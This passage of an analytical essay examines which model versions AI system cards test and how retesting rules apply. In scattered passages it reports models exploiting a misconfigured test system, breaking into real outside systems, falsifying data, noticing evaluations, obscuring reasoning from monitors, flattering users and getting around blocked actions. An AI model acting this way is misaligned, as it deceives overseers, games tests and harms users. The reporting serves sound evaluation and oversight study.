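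This test covered the released model but not the deployed system. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), customers get the model with the safeguards the company developed for its most capable models. The deployed system may therefore resist malicious requests more than the agent tests suggest, but those tests cannot show how much more. The results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also come from offline tests, except where OpenAI says otherwise.

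The most informative practice is to report results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic did this in May 2026 for the hacking skill of Claude Opus 4.8. The model was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 without safeguards and about the same with them. Readers can use the first result to judge what a thief could do with stolen weights, and the second to judge what an ordinary customer could do with the product.

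Testing a model without its safeguards carries its own risks, so the developer needs stronger barriers around the test. During one of OpenAI's hacking tests, the target computer failed to start, and the pre-mitigation o1-preview found a misconfigured control system on the machine running the test and used it to get the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless because its security did not depend on the misconfigured part. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases with more serious consequences, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and one was an early version of Opus 4.6.

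### Why the layers have to be tested together

Testing the model's refusals and the filters separately and then combining the results can be misleading if the two kinds of failure are related. Suppose testers send 1,000 malicious requests to Heron without its filter, and it refuses 800. They then test the filter alone on the same requests, and it blocks 950. If the failures were independent, the filter would miss 5% of the 200 requests that Heron accepts, and 10 harmful answers would get through.

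But a request subtle enough to get past the filter is probably also more likely than average to get a harmful answer from Heron. If the 200 requests that Heron accepts include all 50 that the filter misses, 50 harmful answers get through, five times the estimate. The separate results are compatible with any number from 0 to 50. The testers can find the real number only by sending the requests to the whole system or by checking which requests each layer missed.

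A filter that only blocks requests cannot make the product more harmful than the model alone, so testing the model without it gives a cautious estimate for the requests tested. If Heron accepts 200 of the 1,000 requests by itself, the product should answer no more than about 200. Other safeguards change which model answers. When Fable 5 returned to market in July 2026, users complained that it had become less intelligent. According to paddo, the weights had not changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

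The older model then becomes part of the system, with its own weaknesses. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests for Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. Tests of Fable 5.1's weights could not have revealed these failures, even if the checkpoint had matched the release exactly.

The right version to test therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | Version to test | What the developer should also check |
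|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Helpful-only versions and the release candidate, using the highest score | That the helpful-only version rarely refuses and matches the released model on harmless tasks |
| The model refuses harmful requests by itself | Released model, without filters | That the system prompt in the test matches the claim |
| The filters stop what the model would answer | Deployed system | Which requests each layer misses, and how any fallback model responds |
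| The product withstands determined attackers | Deployed system, with new attacks that adapt to it | That the attacks cover new features, such as image input |
| Earlier weaknesses have not returned | Deployed system, with replayed attacks | Whether the developer trained the model on those attacks |
| Stolen weights would be of little use for causing harm | Helpful-only version made from the final weights | How much further training could add to its ability |

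## What system cards of 2025 and 2026 say about the version tested

OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, six weeks after adding a list of tested checkpoints to the o1 card. The o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025) included such a list from the first day, and OpenAI had run far more of the tests on the released model than it had for o1. Later cards from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic vary considerably in how precisely they identify the tested version, and the newest are not always the most precise.

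### OpenAI's cards for o3-mini and o3

OpenAI's o3-mini system card lists a near-final checkpoint and the launched model. External red teaming and two persuasion studies with human raters used the near-final checkpoint, and every other evaluation used the launched model.

The biggest change from o1 was in the preparedness tests. OpenAI had based o1's risk ratings on a near-final checkpoint, but it ran all of o3-mini's preparedness tests on the final checkpoint except the two persuasion studies. The choice of checkpoint also mattered slightly more for o3-mini, because it was the first OpenAI model to be rated medium for autonomy.

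OpenAI made a familiar argument for the remaining tests, that the two checkpoints shared a base model and the later one had "small incremental post training improvements". Its conclusion was narrower than for o1, whose earlier test results it had called "applicable" to the release. For o3-mini, it claimed only that the "risk recommendations" based on the earlier tests remained valid. This claim is easier to defend because a score can move several points without changing a recommendation, but OpenAI gave no scores to support it in that passage.

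Some of the red-teaming results would probably still hold after a fair amount of further training. In one study, red teamers compared anonymous answers from GPT-4o, o1 and the near-final o3-mini side by side and judged which were safer. Raters at an outside data-labelling company gave o3-mini an 82.4% win rate over GPT-4o, a gap that incremental training is unlikely to reverse. Its win rate against o1 was 49.9%, so a small change could put either model ahead.

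On 4 January, 27 days before the launch, OpenAI also opened the near-final checkpoint to jailbreak attempts in an online arena run by Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack. Attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, about as often as against o1-mini (3.7%) but nearly twice as often as against o1 (1.9%). OpenAI did not report repeating this exercise on the launched model. In OpenAI's automated jailbreak tests, the launched model again performed about as well as o1-mini, resisting 97% of attacks collected from human testers, compared with 95% for o1-mini. This is modest evidence that late training had not weakened the model's defences, though a bridging test would have used the same attacks on both checkpoints.

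OpenAI (2025) was less systematic in its joint April card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The card has no scope section between the training data and the test results, where the o1 and o3-mini cards had one, so readers have to gather details about the versions tested from individual chapters. In the chapter on image-related weaknesses, OpenAI reported that red teamers had received several near-final checkpoints of each model over the testing period. It pooled the red teamers' ratings into one score per model, which hides any difference between the checkpoints.

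Outside assessors received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but METR's results come from earlier checkpoints, which it evaluated over 15 days. METR estimated that o3 could complete tasks that take people about an hour and a half with 50% reliability. OpenAI did not estimate how far the released o3 might exceed this. OpenAI also did not say which version Apollo Research tested for scheming, though Apollo may well have used the launch candidates.

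### From Grok 4 Fast to Grok 4.20

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, disclosed a much larger gap in a single sentence. In xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company stated that it had conducted all its evaluations on "a near-final release checkpoint". It did not date the checkpoint, describe the training that followed or give a reason for applying the results to the release.

Grok 4 Fast was quicker and more efficient than Grok 4. xAI's main conclusion about its dangerous capabilities was that they were close to Grok 4's but lower. The margins were often small. The Grok 4 scores below come from xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

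| Test | Grok 4 Fast, near-final | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology (knowledge relevant to weapons) | 85.2% | 87% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 77.5% | 83% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | 81.4% | 79% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 54.5% | 55% |
| CyBench (40 hacking challenges) | 30% | 43% |
| MakeMeSay (manipulation game) | 12% | 13% |

xAI may have measured the two columns in slightly different ways. If they are comparable, the near-final Grok 4 Fast already beat Grok 4 on one test and was within two points of it on three others. A small late gain could then have made "below Grok 4" false. Even on CyBench, five or six more solved challenges would have closed the gap. The practical risk was limited, because Grok 4 was already on the market and xAI kept its filters for chemical and biological weapons requests in place. But a comparison this close needed scores from the released model.

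The card is also inconsistent about the deployed system. xAI found that instructing Grok 4 Fast to be honest reduced how often it lied, and wrote that it had implemented this measure. Further down the same page, xAI wrote that the deployed system prompt "does not include explicit instructions to avoid deceptive behavior". With reasoning switched on, the instruction lowered the share of test questions the model answered dishonestly from 47% to 21%. Even a reader who knew exactly which checkpoint xAI had tested could not tell from the card whether the deployed system includes the instruction.

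By April 2026 xAI had reversed its default, reporting Grok 4.20's results "on the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated". The exceptions were tests by outsiders, who received an early version to probe the model's refusals and audit it for deception and scheming. The card includes none of their findings, so readers can't compare the early version with the final one.

Some questions remained even when developers tested the final weights. Grok 4.20 can work as a single agent or as several agents together, but xAI measured dangerous capabilities only in single-agent mode. It said these scores came from before safeguards were implemented, but did not explain whether it had switched off filters around the final checkpoint or tested a version without refusal training, in which case the scores would have come from different weights.

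### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no section on the scope of testing and gives no checkpoint name for its main refusal, jailbreak and capability results. Readers would naturally assume that "GPT-6 Astra" means the released model, and the timing of a few tests supports this. OpenAI built two of its alignment tests, which check whether the model respects blocked actions and warnings, after Astra had finished training, so it almost certainly ran them on fully trained weights.

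OpenAI was more specific about the version that some outside testers received. Apollo Research spent three days evaluating what OpenAI called a "near-final, representative version" of Astra. In a simulated research task, this version falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Any later training would have had to change Astra's behaviour enormously to erase that difference. A more serious concern for Apollo was that in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence in either direction.

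SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a "pre-release" checkpoint and a helpful-only one. "Pre-release" could mean an earlier version or the final weights, since a company can hand over the final weights a week before launch. The published scores allow a rough comparison of the two versions, because OpenAI and SecureBio appear to have used the same virology test. In OpenAI's run, Astra scored 55.8% if refusals count as wrong and 63.1% if they count as right, so it refused about 7% of the questions and answered about 60% of the others correctly. SecureBio's score, which also leaves out refused questions, was 57.8%. With 322 questions, chance could easily produce this gap, so the scores give no sign that the two versions differed in this skill.

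Counting refusals both as wrong and as correct also helps when the released model refuses dangerous questions and the helpful-only version lacks its final training. OpenAI can test a model that refuses and still get a cautious upper limit on its score. On 60 questions about hard-to-find laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3% with refusals counted as wrong and 90% with them counted as correct. OpenAI treated Astra as having crossed the 80% threshold. This method works only if refusals are fairly rare, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

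For several harder biology tests, OpenAI also ran a new helpful-only model and used whichever result was closer to the Critical threshold. Astra did better at predicting the effects of protein mutations, and the helpful-only model did better at predicting whether coronaviruses could enter cells. Neither crossed a threshold in these tests. OpenAI did not explain how the helpful-only model's weights were related to the released model's.

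The Astra card gives much more detail about settings than about checkpoints. OpenAI said that it had run its jailbreak tests without production safeguards, and that Gray Swan had tested resistance to planted instructions with safeguards enabled. It reported the rate of harmful actions in simulated office work both with the confirmation policy that users get by default (3.0%) and without it (3.4%). In an August card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it had run safety tests at the lowest available reasoning settings, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest.

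These settings can affect results far more than a few weeks of training. Daybreak Blue is an access programme that lets vetted security workers use OpenAI's models with fewer restrictions. When asked to write small programs that prove a software flaw can be exploited, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI noted in a separate account of Astra's hacking results that those results reflected Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration". A reader who assumed they described the ordinary product would overestimate what most customers can do with it.

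OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers complained of the models getting stuck in unproductive loops and abandoning tasks too soon. OpenAI believed that some of these testers had missed last-minute improvements. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another change, which OpenAI disclosed near the start of the card. The company noticed that both models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. When a developer makes such an adjustment, readers need to know whether each jailbreak score was measured before or after it.

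### The disclosures compared

The table compares these disclosures with those in the revised o1 card and in Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. "Not stated" means only that the developer did not say which version was tested when reporting those results.

| Card | Results from the released version | Results from an earlier version | Reason given for applying the earlier results |
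|---|---|---|---|
| o1, as revised in December 2024 | Refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination, bias | Preparedness tests, red teaming | Same base model, incremental later training |
| o3-mini, January 2025 (OpenAI) | Everything else | Red teaming, two human persuasion studies | Same base model, small later changes |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 (OpenAI) | Not stated for refusal and jailbreak tests | METR's tests, red teaming with images | None given with the results |
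| Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 (xAI) | None | All tests | None |
| Grok 4.20, April 2026 (xAI) | All published results, unless marked otherwise | Outside tests of refusals and deception | None |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Automated biology tests | Most human studies | Snapshot was "representative" |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (OpenAI) | Not stated for the main in-house tests | Apollo's tests, possibly SecureBio's | Apollo's version was "representative" |

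Calling the tested checkpoint "representative" is the weakest of these reasons, because the developer still needs to show that it is. The o1 and o3-mini explanations at least mention what stayed the same between the checkpoints.

OpenAI also carried results over between different models. In September 2026 it did not run the tests for the Critical threshold on GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap relative of Astra, because Luna had scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on all four of the easier biology tests. This reason is better supported than the one OpenAI gave for using one GPT-5 mode as a proxy for another, since it rests on measurements that readers can look up. The inference could still be wrong if Luna were unusually good at the harder skills, but that is unlikely for a model that is weaker at every basic task.

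### Why some tests lag behind

Most of the tests on earlier versions needed people or outside organisations. If the weights change again in the final weeks, a company would have to rehire the same raters and an outside laboratory would have to rerun its tasks, so these are the tests the company is least likely to repeat. This explains the o3-mini list well, and also Anthropic's use of an earlier snapshot for its human studies.

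It does not explain Grok 4 Fast, because none of the tests in that card used human participants. xAI relied on fixed sets of questions, simulated tasks and other models as judges, and could probably have rerun all of them quickly on the released version. The same was true of o1's hacking challenges. In both cases, the company's schedule or priorities are a more likely explanation than the difficulty of the tests.

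Outside testing depends on access as well as speed. Apollo had only three days with Astra, and on one of those days it lacked high-volume access to a version with visible reasoning. Apollo could repeat a test this short on the final weights if the developer delayed the launch by three days. METR's 15 days with o3 would be harder to repeat. An outside group also has to schedule its staff around a date that the developer may move, and it can't start on the final version until the developer has decided which version that is.

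Testing itself causes some of the lag. When testers find a serious problem, the developer should fix it, and the test results then apply only to the earlier version. While searching for new attacks on Astra, OpenAI found additional jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added mitigations. A company that ignored such findings could more easily publish scores that matched its release. A difference between the tested and released versions can therefore reflect good practice, if the developer then tests the repaired version.

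OpenAI handled a similar problem well in one of its hacking tests, where the target, rather than the model, differed from the released version. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, but experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the public version's security protections. OpenAI had Astra adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Without the second run, it would have been unclear whether the missing protections explained Astra's success.

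### What outside reviewers ask for

Reviewers want developers to identify the version they tested, but don't want all testing to wait for the final version. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, considers whether a company ran its final tests on the version it released. Under STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should specify which version they tested and how it relates to the one they released.

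By contrast, METR believes that capability tests on a fully trained model let outsiders give only limited assurances about safety, according to OpenAI's summary of METR's o3 report. Stronger assurances, in METR's view, might require testing models during development, checking for deliberate underperformance and allowing for skills that testers have failed to bring out. A model that can recognise a test and hide its abilities may look harmless at release, and earlier checkpoints could show when it began to do this.

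OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what it writes in its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, to an extent it had not seen in previous models. An early checkpoint would therefore have seemed easier to monitor than the released model. Testing only the final weights would have revealed the problem but not when in training it developed. Some interim checkpoints also worked out from the name of a setting that each question in a biology test had only one correct answer. This flaw in the test contributed to OpenAI's decision to retire it.

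More time and better access would also help. The UK's AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of how easily Astra can be monitored while acting as an agent. It also found that summaries of the model's reasoning were often missing, in up to 80% of cases during long simulated cyberattacks, and warned that this could undermine monitoring if it continued after deployment. The institute could not assume that the service it tested would behave like the one customers received, even if the weights were identical.

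### Whether disclosure has improved since o1

Developers have made clear progress in testing the model they release. OpenAI moved nearly all of its preparedness tests to the launched model within two months of the o1 dispute. xAI went from testing only a near-final checkpoint to reporting results from the deployed one by default. In both companies' later cards, outsiders ran most of the tests identified as using earlier versions. This is a smaller problem than o1's, where OpenAI had based its own risk ratings on the older checkpoint.

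Progress in describing the tested version has been less steady. The o3-mini card is still the clearest of OpenAI's cards compared here, because one short passage covers every test. The Astra card spreads version details across the sections on individual testers, and where there are none, readers have to assume that the results belong to the release. OpenAI could solve this with a table of a dozen rows. Using the same precise name throughout would also help. Even in the o3-mini card, the launched model appears as "o3-mini-jan31-release" in one table and "o3-mini" in the others.

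OpenAI has become better at recording corrections. The revised o1 card still showed its original date, whereas the Astra card opens with a dated log of changes. In one entry, OpenAI explains that it corrected Astra's health scores because it had misconfigured the original tests. In another, it reports that it updated some alignment tests and added new results. Without the second entry, readers might have thought that GPT-5.6 Sol had changed, because it tried to get around a blocked action in 5% of runs of the original test and 7.3% of runs of the revised one. OpenAI also publishes separate cards for some later updates, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers the October versions of those two models.

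All of this evidence comes from the developers' own statements, which outsiders usually cannot check. Paired scores, like those OpenAI published for o1-preview, would make the statements easier to trust. Neither of xAI's cards includes them, and OpenAI did not give them for the version of Astra it called representative. Rerunning even one of Apollo's automated tasks on the released model would have shown whether that description was fair.

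## Updates and stronger modes after testing, and the rules on testing again

A developer can test the exact weights it releases, identify them correctly in the card and still describe something other than what people use. It may sell a mode that uses more computing power on each answer, change the weights later without changing the name, or run the same weights on software with different limits. Some retesting rules address these changes directly, but most let the developer decide whether to retest.

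### More computation per answer

OpenAI offered o1 pro, a mode of o1 that uses more computing power per answer, as part of a $200-a-month subscription. In the launch announcement, OpenAI measured reliability by counting a competition mathematics problem as solved only if the model got it right in all four attempts. o1 solved 67% of the problems and o1 pro 80%. Reliability matters for dangerous tasks because many have several steps. A model that gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time completes the whole task in about 35% of attempts, compared with about 60% if it gets each step right 95% of the time.

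Because neither edition of the o1 card mentions o1 pro, outsiders have no scores for its dangerous abilities or its refusals. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it again published no separate card and referred users to the o3 card because the two shared an underlying model. Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, objected that a system card is meant to describe more than the model. He thought OpenAI should say so if it had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results. Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's scores on the charts, since they presumably differed from o3's.

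OpenAI gave a fuller explanation in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025. The pro mode, gpt-5-thinking-pro, which OpenAI named as the successor to o3-pro, runs the same model as gpt-5-thinking but uses parallel test-time compute, working on a question along several lines at once. OpenAI considered the standard model's safety results "strong proxies" for the pro mode's and did not repeat those tests. It did run its biological tests on the pro mode, because the extra computation could raise scores and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold.

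Testing the ability with the smallest margin was sensible. The case for reusing the safety results is weaker, because extra attempts can also change how often a model answers harmful requests. Suppose Heron, the invented chatbot, has a pro mode that makes nine independent attempts at each request.

| Chance on a single attempt | At least one of nine | At least five of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 60% | Over 99.9% | 73% |
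| Right answer, 40% | 99% | 27% |
| Help with a harmful request, 10% | 61% | 0.1% |

The effect depends on how the mode turns nine attempts into one answer. If it can recognise a successful attempt, as it often can when a hacking command either works or fails, its score will be close to the one in the middle column. If it follows the majority of attempts, it becomes more reliable on questions it usually gets right and may get worse on the others. For refusals, a mode that picks the most helpful attempt could answer far more harmful requests than the standard model, while one that follows the majority would answer almost none. OpenAI has published little about how its pro modes combine attempts, so readers can't tell in which direction its safety results might be wrong.

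For GPT-5.6, released in 2026, OpenAI reported a curve of scores at different levels of reasoning effort instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the highest level tested, a mode that uses more computation will probably score higher still. But a curve for one line of reasoning may not predict the scores of a mode that combines several. Critics complained in 2026 that the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro.

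### New weights under the same name

When OpenAI updated o1 on 17 December 2024, it changed the model's weights through further post-training. This could have affected the model's refusals as well as its software skills, but OpenAI published no new refusal or jailbreak scores with the announcement.

An update can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its name. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

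According to OpenAI's account in May, its offline tests before the release looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests used to approve the release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It came to believe that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Rerunning the same tests would not have caught the problem, and neither would tests of hacking or biology.

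OpenAI later published more evidence about this kind of behaviour, though sometimes after users had the new model. On 3 October 2025, it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced undesirable responses by 65–80%. The company published the addendum on 27 October, so for 24 days people were using a model that no card described. The update made the model safer, but users would have faced the same delay if it had made the model worse.

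By August 2026, OpenAI was running two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. It had updated the model in ordinary ChatGPT conversations but kept the older version in Codex, its programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work, explaining that it had optimised the new version for everyday chats. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for the update, labels the versions "July" and "August" and also covers an August version of the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The card is unusually clear about what OpenAI retested and what it did not.

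| Subject | Version tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals, jailbreaks, mental health | August versions | Mostly level with earlier models, with some declines |
| Biology, High threshold | August versions | Three of four tests above the threshold |
| Biology, Critical threshold | August versions, on two of three tests | Both below the threshold |
| Hacking | Near-final checkpoints | High, but below Critical |
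| AI self-improvement | Not tested | Judged below High because Sol resembled the July version |

The missing biology test is easy to defend because it could not have changed the outcome. Under OpenAI's rule at the time, a model counted as Critical only if it crossed the threshold on most of the three tests, and this model was already below it on the other two.

OpenAI's reason for using near-final checkpoints in the hacking tests is weaker. It had added no "net-new training designed to advance cyber capabilities" between those checkpoints and the launch. This is more specific than "incremental", its word for the changes to o1, but it describes the training's purpose rather than its effect. The late training of o1 would have met the same standard, even though it worked on the weakness that had held down o1's hacking scores. OpenAI also compared the August versions of GPT-5.6 with the July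 versions and found similar hacking ability, which gives the conclusion some independent support.

The retests also found that August Sol did significantly worse than ChatGPT's previous default model in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI had seen no increase in undesirable responses during live trials, so it released the update and planned to investigate why the results disagreed. Live trials had also looked good before the GPT-4o failure. The Sol trials are better evidence because OpenAI was checking for bad responses rather than whether users liked the model, but serious cases may be too rare to show up in a short trial. On the most severe biological requests, August Sol responded safely 95.4% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the July version, which OpenAI treated as no real change.

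The same practice complicates comparisons with older models. OpenAI takes those models' scores from their latest versions, not the versions it released at launch. This is fair to someone choosing between current products, but it can hide a gradual decline. Suppose Heron resisted 95% of jailbreaks at launch and later updates reduced this to 90%. If its successor resists 92%, the new card will show an improvement, although the successor is less resistant than Heron was at launch.

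OpenAI updated its GPT-6 models even more often. On 22 September 2026, it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its card for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported in *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) that the new model scored 12 points higher than the older one on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.0 and came within one point of Astra on the company's general index. Because Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, a gain like this calls for new hacking tests, although a general index does not measure how much hacking skill improved.

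Users could at least tell from the new version number that the model had changed. On 7 October, OpenAI published a card for another update, but the updated models kept the names GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. New weights could have changed both their abilities and their safeguards. The card has sections on refusals, attacks spread over several messages, hostile instructions planted in other material, health advice and hallucinations. OpenAI also tested whether the models obeyed restrictions and were honest about what had blocked their work. These tests cover much of what a change in post-training might damage, including behaviour that OpenAI had not measured before the GPT-4o update.

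A reader who knows only that an app runs "GPT-6 Luna" still needs the date to know which test results apply. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for a further Luna update on 29 October, the third document on that model in 37 days. Three days earlier, OpenAI had published its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for GPT-6.1 Terra, which includes a test of whether that model declines to exploit a trap planted in difficult hacking problems.

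### The same weights on different servers

Even if the weights stay the same, the software and hardware that run them can limit what users do. A provider may restrict answer length or the number of images in a request. It may also store the weights at lower precision to save memory, or use different software to interpret the model's tool calls.

In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) measured how large these differences could be. The researchers work at Iterate.ai, which sells AI software to companies. Their Iterate Business Intelligence Benchmark has 128 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, charts, tools and databases. They ran it on one set of model weights through two hosting companies, both using the same 8-bit number format. The model scored 26.12 through DeepInfra and 62.25 through CoreWeave.

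A later check found two hidden limits. DeepInfra rejected any request with more than four images, while some tasks needed 13. CoreWeave advertised a maximum answer length of 262,144 tokens but cut answers off at 32,768. The benchmark counts failed requests as failures of the system, so a model can lose points for tasks it could not attempt. If Heron solves 60 of 100 tasks but its provider blocks 20 of them, it solved 75% of the 80 it could attempt.

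The 36-point gap is only a rough measure of the two limits' effect. The researchers ran each configuration once, so they couldn't estimate how much scores vary between runs, and they discovered the limits only afterwards. A separate comparison, also with matching weights and precision, found a smaller gap, with scores of 77.38 and 82.54. The 95% interval for the difference ran from almost zero to 10.6 points, and the two set-ups also used different generations of the testing software. The benchmark's tasks are also private, so outsiders cannot check how typical they are of office work.

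The researchers examined 18 other benchmarks, all of which reported scores under the model's advertised name. But they found no documented case in which a published benchmark attributed a provider's limit to the model. Proving such a case would require records of how each request was served, which leaderboards don't keep. The results show that this error is possible, but not that it is common.

The researchers conclude that scores from two serving routes should never be treated as interchangeable. This is too strict for a system card, because the developer usually controls both the test set-up and the product and can compare them directly. The main danger for a capability claim is a test set-up with tighter limits than the product. For example, if testers cap answers at 32,768 tokens and customers later get 262,144, the card could understate what the model can do in a long hacking task. The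 developer could check this by rerunning only the tasks that reached the cap.

Serving changes can also affect safeguards. Lower precision may alter some refusals, and a new route might not pass every request through the same filters. *IB²* did not test either possibility. If only the serving software has changed, the developer can start by sending a sample of harmful requests through the old and new routes and checking the filter logs where the results differ.

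### When company policies call for new tests

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework dropped the 2023 rule that tied new tests to a doubling of effective compute. The 2025 edition applies to every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. The company was preparing to replace this edition by August 2026.

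The 2025 edition of OpenAI's framework applies to an existing model when a significant change in deployment makes the earlier report on its capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applicable. OpenAI's examples include letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding major features. The framework also applies to an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one trained to imitate a larger one) if its capabilities increase unexpectedly and significantly. OpenAI sets no fixed allowance for growth between tests, but staff are meant to look more closely when a score approaches the level that would indicate a dangerous ability.

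These rules cover only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. The sycophancy caused by the GPT-4o update would therefore not have been enough to require new tests under the 2025 edition. OpenAI has separate safety processes for less severe harms.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a numerical margin. The first version, from September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every three months. Anthropic aimed to set its warning thresholds far enough below the dangerous level to leave room for a sixfold increase. Effective compute could then grow fourfold between tests without the model reaching that level, provided the warning tests worked.

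In October 2024, Anthropic kept the factor of four but changed the other trigger to six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. It also replaced the sixfold buffer with an informal forecast of how much further training and elicitation might raise the results before the next full round of testing. A forecast can use evidence about the particular model, but outsiders can check a fixed factor more easily.

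Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, relies more on regular reports. Anthropic commits to publishing a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it has to explain how that model affects the report's analysis. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

Google DeepMind also moved away from fixed testing intervals. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Later editions use an alert threshold set below the level at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra protection. The threshold should be low enough to flag a model that might reach that level before the next tests. Under the September 2025 edition, a later version of a released model needs a further risk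 assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

Suppose the dangerous level is a score of 60, scores rise by about 3 points a month and the company tests every four months. The alert threshold should then be no higher than 48, because scores would rise about 12 points between tests. This buffer is enough if progress is steady, but o1-preview gained 13 points on SWE-bench Verified in its last stage of training alone. A company that sets its threshold from monthly averages would need an additional allowance for late training.

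### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety and security chapter, which covers risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Before placing a covered model on the market, a signatory must carry out a full risk assessment and send a Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office.

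The Code reduces the burden for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which it calls a safe reference model. The signatory makes this comparison separately for each risk. If the model qualifies, the main saving is that the signatory does not have to use independent outside evaluators for that risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have completed the Code's full assessment. The signatory must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

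1. The signatory does not foresee a materially different way for it to cause the harm.
2. Its scores on suitable quick benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The benchmark condition resembles a bridging test, but it sets no minimum number of questions and does not define negligible error, so a small test could miss an important gain. The condition on known differences provides some protection, because a developer cannot rely on equal scores if it knows it has improved a relevant skill.

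After release, the signatory must update its Model Report if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include serious incidents, evidence that earlier tests were inaccurate, and material changes in capability from further post-training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use. If the signatory plans the change itself, it must finish the assessment and update the report before making the change available. For its most capable models, it must also provide an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when nothing relevant has changed.

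The Code therefore covers pro modes more directly than the company policies do. Extra computation can require an updated report even if the weights are identical, but the signatory still decides whether the change is material. When deciding what risk is acceptable, the signatory must also include a safety margin for later capability gains and for abilities that testers missed. The Code does not specify the size of this margin.

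### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also use the report to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

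The law requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a modification is large enough to require a new report, but it does not define "substantially modified". One company could use a rise in benchmark scores, and another could use the amount of extra training. The law also doesn't specify which tests a developer must run on a modified model, but the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

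SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a model can become a frontier model through post-training. Once a model is above the threshold, the amount of extra computing power used for an update does not determine whether the update is substantial. A small amount of training could completely change which requests the model refuses, while a longer run might only improve its writing.

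### The o1 change under these rules
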